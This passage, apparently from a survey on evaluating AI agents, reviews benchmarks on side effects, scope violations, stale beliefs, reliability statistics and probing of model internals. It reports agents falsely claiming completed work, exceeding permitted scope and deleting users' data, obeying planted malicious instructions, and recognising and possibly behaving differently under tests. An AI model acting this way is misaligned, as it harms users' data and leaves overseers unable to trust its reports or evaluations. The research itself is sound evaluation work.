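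Nine models took the test without documentation of the services. Their pass rates ranged from 29 per cent of runs for Llama 4 Scout to 76 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The published scores don't separate failed runs with side effects from those that only left something undone. Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors in about 4,000 runs, but none of the 32 error types is an unwanted change to unrelated data. The benchmark can detect side effects, but its results don't show how common they were.

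The error analysis is more informative about changes that agents report but didn't make. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub", a shared collection of files in Box, and add eight files to it. It made up an identifier for the hub, got empty values back, and reported that it had created the hub and added all eight files. Comparing an agent's final message with the state diff is an easy way to check its beliefs about what it has changed.

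With Box's documentation in the prompt, the same model created the hub and then listed its contents to check the result. Box opened hubs to outside programs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Documentation raised scores by 19 points on hub tasks but only about 3 on other Box tasks, presumably because the models had already learned the older functions in training.

### What a clean state diff can miss

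The office example assumes that some table records whether the link works. A real file store might record only the address the link points to. Archiving the report moves it but leaves that address unchanged, so the state diff contains nothing about the link and the agent passes. This is the ramification problem again, since comparing snapshots of the tables reveals an indirect effect only if a table records it.

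Pysklo and colleagues also left notifications, analytics and caching out of their copies of the services, on the grounds that the agent cannot see them, although people would see any unwanted notifications they received. The copies might also lack effects that no documentation mentions, because the researchers built them from public documentation. The researchers did compare the copies with the live services, but mainly checked that replies had the same structure and error codes.

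Two snapshots also miss anything an agent does and then undoes. If the office agent shares the report with the wrong colleague and withdraws access a minute later, the access list ends up as it was, but the colleague may have read the report. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term *collateral damage* for changes during an ordinary task that go beyond what the user authorised, and argues that evaluators should check every step that changes the state, not only the final state.

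### Tests that must keep passing

Long before there were AI agents, programmers who repaired a program reran its old tests to check that they hadn't broken anything. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks based on real bug reports, includes this check in its scoring. As Tan, Meng and colleagues explain in *SWE-Touch* (2026), a repair counts only if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and every test that passed before still passes.

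Each of these keep-passing tests resembles a frame axiom about the program's behaviour, such as "repairing the date format leaves the login page working". Unlike the closed-world rule, they protect only what somebody thought to test. But a closed-world rule would be hard to apply to source code, since a bug usually has many correct repairs that change different lines. The tests also run the program, so they can detect indirect effects that a comparison of tables can miss. For example, a test that opens the public link fails after archiving, whatever the tables contain.

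*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such tests can miss. While an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, a simulated collaborator added a new function to the code. The agent used the function and later removed it. All 39 of the task's original tests passed, and only an extra check for the collaborator's function revealed the loss.

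### Acting on the wrong object, or on too many

A list of permitted changes can only be written if someone knows what the user wanted, and real instructions are often vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench to test what agents do with vague instructions. It has 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and how far a mistake could spread (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same across all wordings of a task.

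For each task, the researchers wrote down which objects the agent should change and which must stay untouched. They compared the environment before and after each run and examined the agent's commands. Across five combinations of model and agent software, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. Agents often asked a question or stopped instead of acting, so they crossed a boundary in a smaller share of all runs, 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

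Most of this comes from agents guessing at the target. When the prompt named the target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the runs with an action were entirely correct. When several objects fitted the description, only 8.6 per cent were, and agents acted on a wrong object in three-quarters of the runs. An agent that deletes the wrong branch is wrong about which branch the user meant, which it could have settled by asking. It may still understand correctly what deletion does. Agents were almost as likely to act when the prompt put the work on a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5 per cent).

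Persistence assumptions are more likely to matter in tasks with shared settings, such as the rules that route traffic to several services. An agent that edits such a rule to fix one service can change the behaviour of others. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic and in 77.2 per cent on infrastructure, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 per cent in the other areas. Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure figure as a trend because it is based on few tasks. The benchmark has no step where agents predict the effects of an edit before making it, so we can't tell which agents foresaw the effect on other services.

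*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in project folders with source code, configuration files and a history of changes. In 289 tasks, someone has planted malicious instructions in the files, so failures there mostly mean that the agent obeyed the wrong person. The other 427 are closer to the office example. In 186 of these, the request is harmless but the agent can carry it out safely or riskily, for example by running a clean-up routine that may delete a shared cache. In the other 241, a file or comment in the project contains a warning that the requested step is dangerous there.

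The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, committed a harmful violation in 54.7 per cent of its runs, or about 47 per cent if we include runs in which it neither completed the task nor caused harm. On average, models committed violations in 68.3 per cent of tasks with a risky shortcut and 82.5 per cent of those with a warning. The average for tasks with planted instructions was 70.1 per cent, so the absence of an attacker made little difference.

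These rates can include runs that caused no damage, because recommending an unsafe step is enough to count as a violation. A run is counted if a command matches a list of harmful patterns, if the recorded changes break a general safety rule, or if a language model judge finds harm. The rates also do not measure what the models predicted. An agent that ignores a warning may never have opened the file that contains it. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped for safety reasons after the harmful step in 9 per cent of its harmful runs, which might mean that it had not predicted the consequences. Both benchmarks used models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

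### Tasks in which the right change is none

Suppose the client complains about the dead link on Monday, a colleague repairs it on Tuesday, and the office agent receives the complaint on Wednesday. The agent should open the link, see that it works and leave it alone. If the agent starts a repair without checking, it has made a missed-change error, because it assumed that the link was still broken.

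Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench, applied the correct repair to each program and then gave the agent the old bug report. Any edit to the program itself counted as a failure, though agents could change tests and documentation. Five recent models made needless edits in 35 to 65 per cent of cases, even though the repair was the latest entry in the project's history.

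The researchers found two causes in the agents' records. Often the agent never tried to reproduce the bug, so it probably relied on the bug report. In other runs, the agent found that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway.

A comparison of prompts suggests that stale beliefs are the smaller part of the problem:

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaves the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini leaves the code alone |
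|---|---|---|
| the bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone if nothing is wrong | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to one model and made the other worse, which suggests that they weren't editing mainly because they thought the bug was still there. This isn't conclusive, since an agent can ignore the instruction or reproduce the bug badly. Telling them that changing nothing was an acceptable result did help. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason raised its score by only about four points, within the margin of error.

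The instruction that allowed agents to change nothing made them less likely to disturb working code, but also more likely to leave broken code as it was. In a further 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty repair, so the program still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the program in 29.3 per cent of these tasks with only the bug report, and in 18.7 per cent with the instruction. GPT-5.4 mini edited it in 6.4 per cent with the instruction.

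### When someone else changes the workspace

The completeness assumption behind successor state axioms fails when other people can change things, which is often the case for coding agents. Tan and colleagues analysed records of real coding sessions and found that users changed the project's files in 59 per cent of sessions. A good agent would notice such changes and reread the files before relying on what it had read earlier.

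To test this, Tan and colleagues had a simulated user interfere with 200 SWE-bench tasks. Whenever the agent read or edited the relevant part of the program, the simulated user could make a change there, up to three times per task, and send a message about it. The changes averaged seven lines and looked plausible, but they conflicted with the repair. The official solution passed the tests on its own but failed when combined with the user's change.

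This interference lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points. The drop was smallest for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 (1.3 points) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.8 points), while Qwen3-Coder-480B dropped 16.5 points. Of the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference, 63.3 per cent ended with the user's conflicting code still in effect.

A user who changes the code, explains the change and puts it back after the agent removes it seems to want it there. An agent that then keeps the change may be deferring to the user, so this result may not show that agents hold on to an outdated picture of the code. In ordinary work, deferring would often be right.

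Tan and colleagues ran some further tests that help to separate these explanations. Four models received the messages without the changes, or the changes without the messages:

| Model | Messages only | Changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The figures are changes in the percentage of tasks solved, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. Still, the silent changes lowered every model's score, and adding messages did not consistently lower scores further, so deference to the user's words cannot explain most of the loss. Interruption alone cannot explain it either, because seven models lost only 0.1 points on average when the user's changes were compatible with the repair.

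Even when the change is silent, a failure doesn't necessarily show that the agent's beliefs were stale. An agent that never rereads the code has an outdated picture of it, but one that rereads it may take the new lines for part of the original program and build on them. That agent knows what the code contains but hasn't seen that it is wrong. The strongest models mostly failed for a different reason. In 79.3 per cent of the failures that the researchers examined for Claude Opus 4.8, the agent had revised or removed the user's change, so it had evidently noticed the code, but its own repair still failed.

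Huang and colleagues tested newer models with a wider range of changes. They let an agent work on a task, saved the full state partway through, and ran the agent twice from that point, once undisturbed and once with a change to the code, the tools, the goal or the available evidence. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded in 67.35 per cent of the undisturbed runs and 24.79 per cent of the disturbed ones.

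Ten of the 120 scenarios concern stale evidence. The agent has a result that describes an earlier state of the project, and must obtain a new one before it edits the code or declares the task finished. None of the 17 systems succeeded both with and without the change in any of these scenarios. But the scoring is strict, and a continuation fails if the agent skips a required check of the current evidence, even if its code is right. In one case, an agent checked the current evidence and edited the code, but did not check the evidence again. The original tests passed, but the agent failed because it skipped the second check and because its edits went beyond the permitted scope.

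An experiment with five of the systems provides the best evidence that outdated information itself causes some of the failures. Huang and colleagues first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it read the current state, and finally also deleted the conversation from before the change. In four of the five systems, deleting the old conversation brought the largest improvement. This is consistent with the agents having relied on old observations that were still in the conversation, although a shorter prompt may also help for other reasons. Even with all three aids, the systems succeeded in both continuations, or finished before the change, only 10.9 to 17.5 per cent of the time.

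Agents can also lose track of changes they have made themselves. For example, an agent's code may place an order and then fail before it updates a list. If the agent runs all the code again, it places a second order. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for such cases in records from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and used the state of the databases to confirm them. They estimate that agents caused lasting harm after 24.6 per cent of these partial failures. In two-thirds of the harmful cases, the agent repeated something it had already done, as one would expect if it acted as though the earlier step had not happened. In the rest, it deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

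### Beliefs, requirements and the four audit tasks

All of these tests record what an agent did, and most failures could come from either a mistaken belief or a breached requirement. The table lists both possibilities for each test, and any result that helps tell them apart.

| Test | Possible mistaken belief | Possible breach of a requirement | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues | an action has no side effects | changing unrelated data | none for side effects; final messages reveal some false changes |
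| Ji and colleagues | a shared setting affects only one service | acting on objects the user did not mean | none |
| Hu and colleagues | a shortcut leaves other people's data intact | ignoring a warning | very little; some agents stopped after the harm |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | the bug is still there | editing code that works | prompts and records, which point mostly to the requirement |
| Tan and colleagues | the code is as it was | keeping code that conflicts with the task | silent changes, which rule out the message as the main cause |
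| Huang and colleagues | old evidence still holds | removing a collaborator's work | deleting the old conversation, which points partly to belief |
| Trofimov and Novikov | earlier steps did not take effect | deleting users' data | repeated actions, which suggest a missed change |

Of the four audit tasks, these methods help most with checking, because a state diff shows what each action changed, at least in the tables. But the diff describes only the file store. The agent may archive the report, pass a test that correctly lists the link as an expected change, and still believe that the link works. The email to the client would be the first sign of this mistake, so testing the agent's belief requires a second step that depends on the link.

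For the same reason, the methods hardly help with listing. A clean run doesn't reveal whether the agent knew that its actions would leave everything else alone, checked beforehand or was lucky. (How far clean runs support an estimate of the failure rate is a separate question.)

Tracing a failure becomes easier up to a point, because a state diff identifies the record that changed and the log usually shows which command changed it. The log alone is a poor substitute for the diff. When Trofimov and Novikov searched for repeated calls, they found 75 per cent of the duplicated actions but only 41 per cent of all the harm. It is harder to trace the command to the assumption behind it. Experiments that vary one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the old conversation, can show what causes failures on average, but not what caused the particular failure an auditor is examining.

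These tests don't correct assumptions, but they can show whether a correction has been applied too broadly. Gloaguen and colleagues found the problem with the instruction that stopped agents from editing repaired programs only when they tried it on programs that were still broken. The office agent would need a similar check on renaming after any lesson about archiving and links.

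## How much a passed test proves

Suppose the office agent carries out 300 tasks in a disposable copy of the file store. A program compares each state diff with the expected changes, opens every link the agent emails, and finds nothing wrong. An auditor who can't read the agent's persistence assumptions may have to rely on this record instead. If the tasks are a fair sample of the agent's real work, a short calculation shows how much the record proves.

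### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, the proportion of tasks it gets wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

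The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If an agent has no failures in n independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. An agent with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than one time in 20.

For 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, that still allows ten failures a day. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

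Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. If a system gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones.

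The trials also have to be independent, but test tasks are often variants of one another. Suppose the 300 tasks are 25 variants of each of 12 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of only 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4 per cent.

An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer declares each failure fixed and restarts the count, the agent will eventually complete 300 clean trials in a row, even if none of the fixes had any effect.

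### Sixty pairs and a million contexts

Six state diffs, one per action, would be enough to check all 60 action-fluent pairs only if an action's effects didn't depend on circumstances. Effects usually do, and a language model's behaviour also varies. To bound each pair's failure rate at 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs 30,000 trials without a failure for each pair, or 1.8 million in all.

Because the state diff lets one run of an action test all ten fluents, the auditor needs only 180,000 runs. However, if every pair failed slightly more often than 1 in 10,000, about three of the 60 would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident of all 60 bounds together, the auditor needs about 71,000 runs of each action, or 425,000 in total. At a minute each, these would take about three days on 100 copies of the file store, which is a lot of testing for an office agent but possible.

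Covering every circumstance is harder because the number of contexts doubles with each yes-or-no condition, like the rows in ONCOCIN's tables. Twenty conditions, such as whether a colleague has the report open or whether the archive is on another server, give 1,048,576 contexts. Trying all six actions once in each takes about 6.3 million runs, and ten more conditions would multiply that by 1,024. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, notes that this kind of exhaustive counting avoids assumptions about which inputs are likely, but the work required grows exponentially.

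An auditor who samples at random does not have to test every context. The rule of three holds however many contexts there are, provided that the auditor samples them in proportion to how often they occur in use. But the rule bounds only the overall failure rate, so an agent could fail every time in a rare context and still pass.

A successor state axiom covers all the contexts. The axiom for links mentions none of the 20 conditions, so it gives an answer in all 1,048,576 contexts. But it is correct only if the model of the file store behind it is accurate. If archiving breaks links only when the archive is on another server, for example, the axiom is wrong about archiving in half of the contexts.

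Statistics can't settle whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough. *Bounding the Black Box* compares the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility, and argues that regulators should set the number publicly before anyone tests the system.

### Testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers met these limits long before language models existed. An airliner's critical systems must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait over a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among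 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. The office agent benefits somewhat in the same way, because its copies can run overnight without waiting for real requests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of complete ignorance, the chance of a further t hours without one is

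$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours we can give only even odds that the next 1,000 will be clean. If we count actions instead of hours, the office agent's 300 clean trials give it a 23 per cent chance of completing a day of 1,000 actions without a failure.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data on a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time.

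Airliners nevertheless get certified. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that engineers combine tests with a detailed understanding of how the system works and why it should be safe. If this understanding gives them 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more, compared with about n from tests alone. They can then put a few aircraft into service and use each year's experience to justify the next year of operation.

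Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that machine-learned components qualify for this tenfold credit, because nobody understands well enough how they work. Written axioms can therefore add to the value of tests rather than replace them, since a readable theory can make each test count for more. But the credit is valid only if the confidence is justified. The office designer was confident about links, and a few tests of other actions would have increased that confidence without exposing the mistake.

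### Models that pass the same tests

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a problem they called *underspecification*. They trained models that differed only in incidental choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models did about equally well on held-out data, which resembled their training data, but their performance differed when conditions changed. For example, models that screened photographs of the eye for disease varied in accuracy when the photographs came from a type of camera not used for the training data. Held-out scores could not be used to tell which models would do well under the new conditions.

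Two versions of the office agent could differ in the same way. One has learned that links survive every action, and the other that links break when a file moves. If no test task archives a report with a public link, both versions pass.

Recent work makes it less likely that two large language models differ widely on common material, but it is less reassuring about unusual cases, such as what one particular file store does to public links. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that started from different random numbers. Late in training, larger models came to agree with each other again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable on rare words than on common ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) analysed 50 training runs of models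 with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that most went much the same way, with a few outliers.

Written theories can be underspecified too. The designer's axiom for links and the correct one give the same results for five of the six actions, so testing those five can't distinguish them. But anyone who reads the two axioms can see that they differ on archiving, whereas an auditor comparing two language models has to search for a task on which they differ.

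The rule of three is also unreliable when tests don't match real use. Suppose one test task in 1,000 archives a report with a public link, while one real task in ten does. The chance that none of the 300 test tasks is of this kind is 74 per cent. An agent that always gets such tasks wrong would probably pass, then fail 100 times a day, when the rule's upper limit was ten. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. If the tests are expected to trigger the condition at most a few times, no method that looks only at inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk.

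The obvious remedy is to test on real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they measured the same misbehaviours in real traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

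The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This matters for the office agent because almost all of its work changes the state of a file store, which the simulation would have to imitate. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better where rates had changed substantially.

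### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of real work gives misleading results if the agent notices that it is a copy and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent work and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

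Models rarely say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' internal activity. When they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. An auditor who searches transcripts for such remarks could therefore miss most cases. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

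The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims need to specify which aspect of test awareness they measure.

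Most of this research concerns honesty and harmful conduct, where a model may know what the evaluator wants to see. A mistaken default is probably harder to conceal, because an agent that doesn't know that archiving breaks links can't produce the right answer merely by suspecting a test. But the suspicion might make it more careful, so that it opens the link before sending it, or less careful, because nothing real is at stake. More trials don't help with this problem, since 30,000 clean runs by an agent that recognises the copy show only how it behaves in copies. A program that acts on what it proves from written axioms uses the same axioms in the copy and in the real system, unless someone has given it a fluent for being tested.

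### Getting more evidence from each test

Random tests are inefficient when the auditor already suspects a particular fault. Kaur shows that the strength of a test's evidence depends on how differently good and bad systems would perform on it. Suppose the test asks an agent to archive a report with a public link and then send the client that link. An agent with the wrong default about links would fail 90 per cent of the time, and an agent without it 10 per cent of the time. A clean run is nine times as likely from the good agent (0.9 against 0.1), so it cuts the odds that the agent has the wrong default to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a random benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. To use the targeted test, however, the auditor must think of links in the first place and measure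 the 90 per cent failure rate on an agent known to have the fault.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address the failures nobody has thought of. They estimate the chance that the next session will contain a *new type* of failure, on the assumption that the developer deals with the known types. The core of their method is an imaginary bet that this chance is below some limit, say 10 per cent:

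1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money.
2. A session without a new type of failure multiplies the money by 1.1 if the gambler bets as much as the rules allow.
3. A session with a new type multiplies it by 0.1.
4. Testing stops when the money reaches 20.

If the true chance of failure is 10 per cent or more, the bets do not make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the result after every session and stop when it looks good, which the rule of three does not allow. If no failures appear, testing stops after 32 sessions, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because new types of failure are common at first.

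On records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 types, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to get below the 10 per cent limit, about 100 times as many as it needs for an agent that never fails. Using a cheaper, imperfect judge and checking only some of its verdicts reduced the number of fully checked sessions to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

The method also lets the auditor choose tasks adaptively. Suppose reports with public links make up 1 per cent of real work and the auditor raises them to half of the test tasks. A new failure on such a task counts for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and one on any other task for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. To calculate these weights, the auditor must know how common each kind of task is in real use. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying trained control programs, also suggests extending a test only when early results are promising. But its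 standard bound assumes a fixed number of trials, so repeated checks would weaken the stated confidence.

Monitoring in use avoids having to guess what real work looks like. At 1,000 actions a day, the office agent completes 30,000 in a month, so a month without failures bounds its overall failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But at exactly that rate, three failures would be expected in the month, and real clients would receive those dead links. The monitor must also be able to detect the failure. If no table records whether a link works, even a million clean state diffs prove nothing about links. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made enormous test runs feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judge of the results now matter more.

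Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely less on the learned component. They would surround it with simpler programs, called guards, that engineers can understand and verify. For the office agent, a guard could open every link in an outgoing email and hold back the message if one is dead. This would stop the error without anyone having to find out what the agent has learned about archiving. But this guard covers only links in emails, and someone would have to write others for other kinds of damage.

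### Axioms also need testing against the world

An advocate of testing can reply that axioms face the same statistical limits, because a proof can't show that its axioms match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 paper that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

Aviation provides some evidence on where such mistakes arise. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. Failures have come from the requirements themselves, including wrong or missing assumptions about the environment. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The office designer made the same kind of mistake about links.

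The designer and a tester of the agent would each need about 30,000 renamings with no broken links to establish that links survive all but 1 renaming in 10,000. The designer may need far fewer after reading the file store's code, but would then be relying on an argument about how the store works as well as on a sample.

The learned agent still requires more testing than the written theory. With the written theory, the auditor samples only the file store, because a proof shows what the program will conclude from its axioms. Those results stay valid when someone rewrites the program, as long as the store doesn't change. With the learned agent, the auditor also has to sample the agent's behaviour and repeat the tests for every new version of the model. If one state diff refutes the axiom about archiving, the resulting correction applies in every context, whereas one dead link from the agent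 shows only that it failed on that task.

Testing the agent on whole tasks has the advantage of not depending on the designer's list of fluents. A trial in which a simulated client clicks on everything in the email could reveal the dead link even if the designer had never thought of public links.

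## Experiments that look for persistence assumptions inside the model

A tester who samples the office agent's behaviour doesn't look inside it, but its developer can read every number there. If some pattern in those numbers represented "the public link works", an auditor could check for it after the agent archives the report and before any email goes out. Nobody seems to have looked for assumptions about file stores in this way. The closest experiments use toy worlds of boxes, beakers and shuffled objects, where researchers know the true state at every step.

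### How researchers read and alter activations

A language model splits its text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. A medium-sized model might have 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from these activations. In the office, an auditor would run the agent's model on many texts in which the link works at the end and many in which it is dead, and record the activations z at a chosen token. Training then finds one list of weights for each answer, u₁ for "works" and u₂ for "dead", so that the right answer usually gives the larger product:

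$$\text{reading} = \arg\max_i \; u_i \cdot z.$$

The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

A probe's accuracy can look better than it is when much of the state it predicts ends up unchanged. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two early models, BART and T5, on texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Their probes recovered the final contents of about 75 per cent of the beakers, but guessing that every beaker kept its original contents would have been right for 62.7 per cent. The difference was clearer when every beaker in a state had to be correct. The better probe recovered 14.3 per cent of these complete states, and the no-change guess recovered none.

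A probe might also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. The activations contain traces of the words in the text, so a probe could learn from its training examples that "archive" goes with "dead link", even if the model had made no such connection. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes a control for this. Jin and Rinard trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid and probed it for the robot's situation. They then trained a second probe on the same activations, but with labels that follow altered rules for what the commands do. If the first probe's accuracy came only from its own training, the second should do about as well, provided the altered rules are no harder to learn. The first probe was more accurate, so some of its accuracy came from the model. An auditor could likewise train a second probe on labels from an imaginary file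 store in which renaming breaks links and archiving doesn't.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers test use by changing the activations and watching the output. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, explain the usual method, *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on a clean text and save its activations.
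2. Run it on a corrupted text that differs in one respect and has a different right answer.
3. Run the corrupted text again, but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

If D is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, the measure is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

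A value near 1 means the overwritten activations restore the clean answer almost completely, and a value near 0 means they make no difference.

Li, Nye and Andreas had tried a simpler transplant in 2021. They took the activations for a text in which someone empties one beaker and inserted the activations for the description of a second beaker, taken from a text in which the second beaker ends up empty. T5 then wrote instructions compatible with both beakers being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts. So the model used at least some of what the probes had found. However, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that tests of such models' predictions disagreed with the probe results, which suggests that the models either weren't capturing the state or weren't using it.

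### Whether there is a stored state to read

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models handle changes described in ordinary English. Each text in its task first lists the objects in seven numbered boxes, for example an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. It then describes up to 12 operations, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the right objects. Tang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with about 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

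A model could solve this task by keeping an up-to-date record of all seven boxes, as a STRIPS program does with its database. It could also leave the operations unprocessed until the text names a box, then collect what is relevant. To find out which, the researchers trained two sets of probes on the activations at the final word, "the". The *global* probes predicted where each of 100 possible objects was, with "nowhere" as an option. The *local* probes predicted only whether each object was in the named box. Since most of the 100 objects don't appear in a given text, the researchers scored the probes on the objects that do.

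In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (guessing would give about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (guessing would give about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Other probes could tell which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations contained information about the other boxes' contents, but it was not sorted by box.

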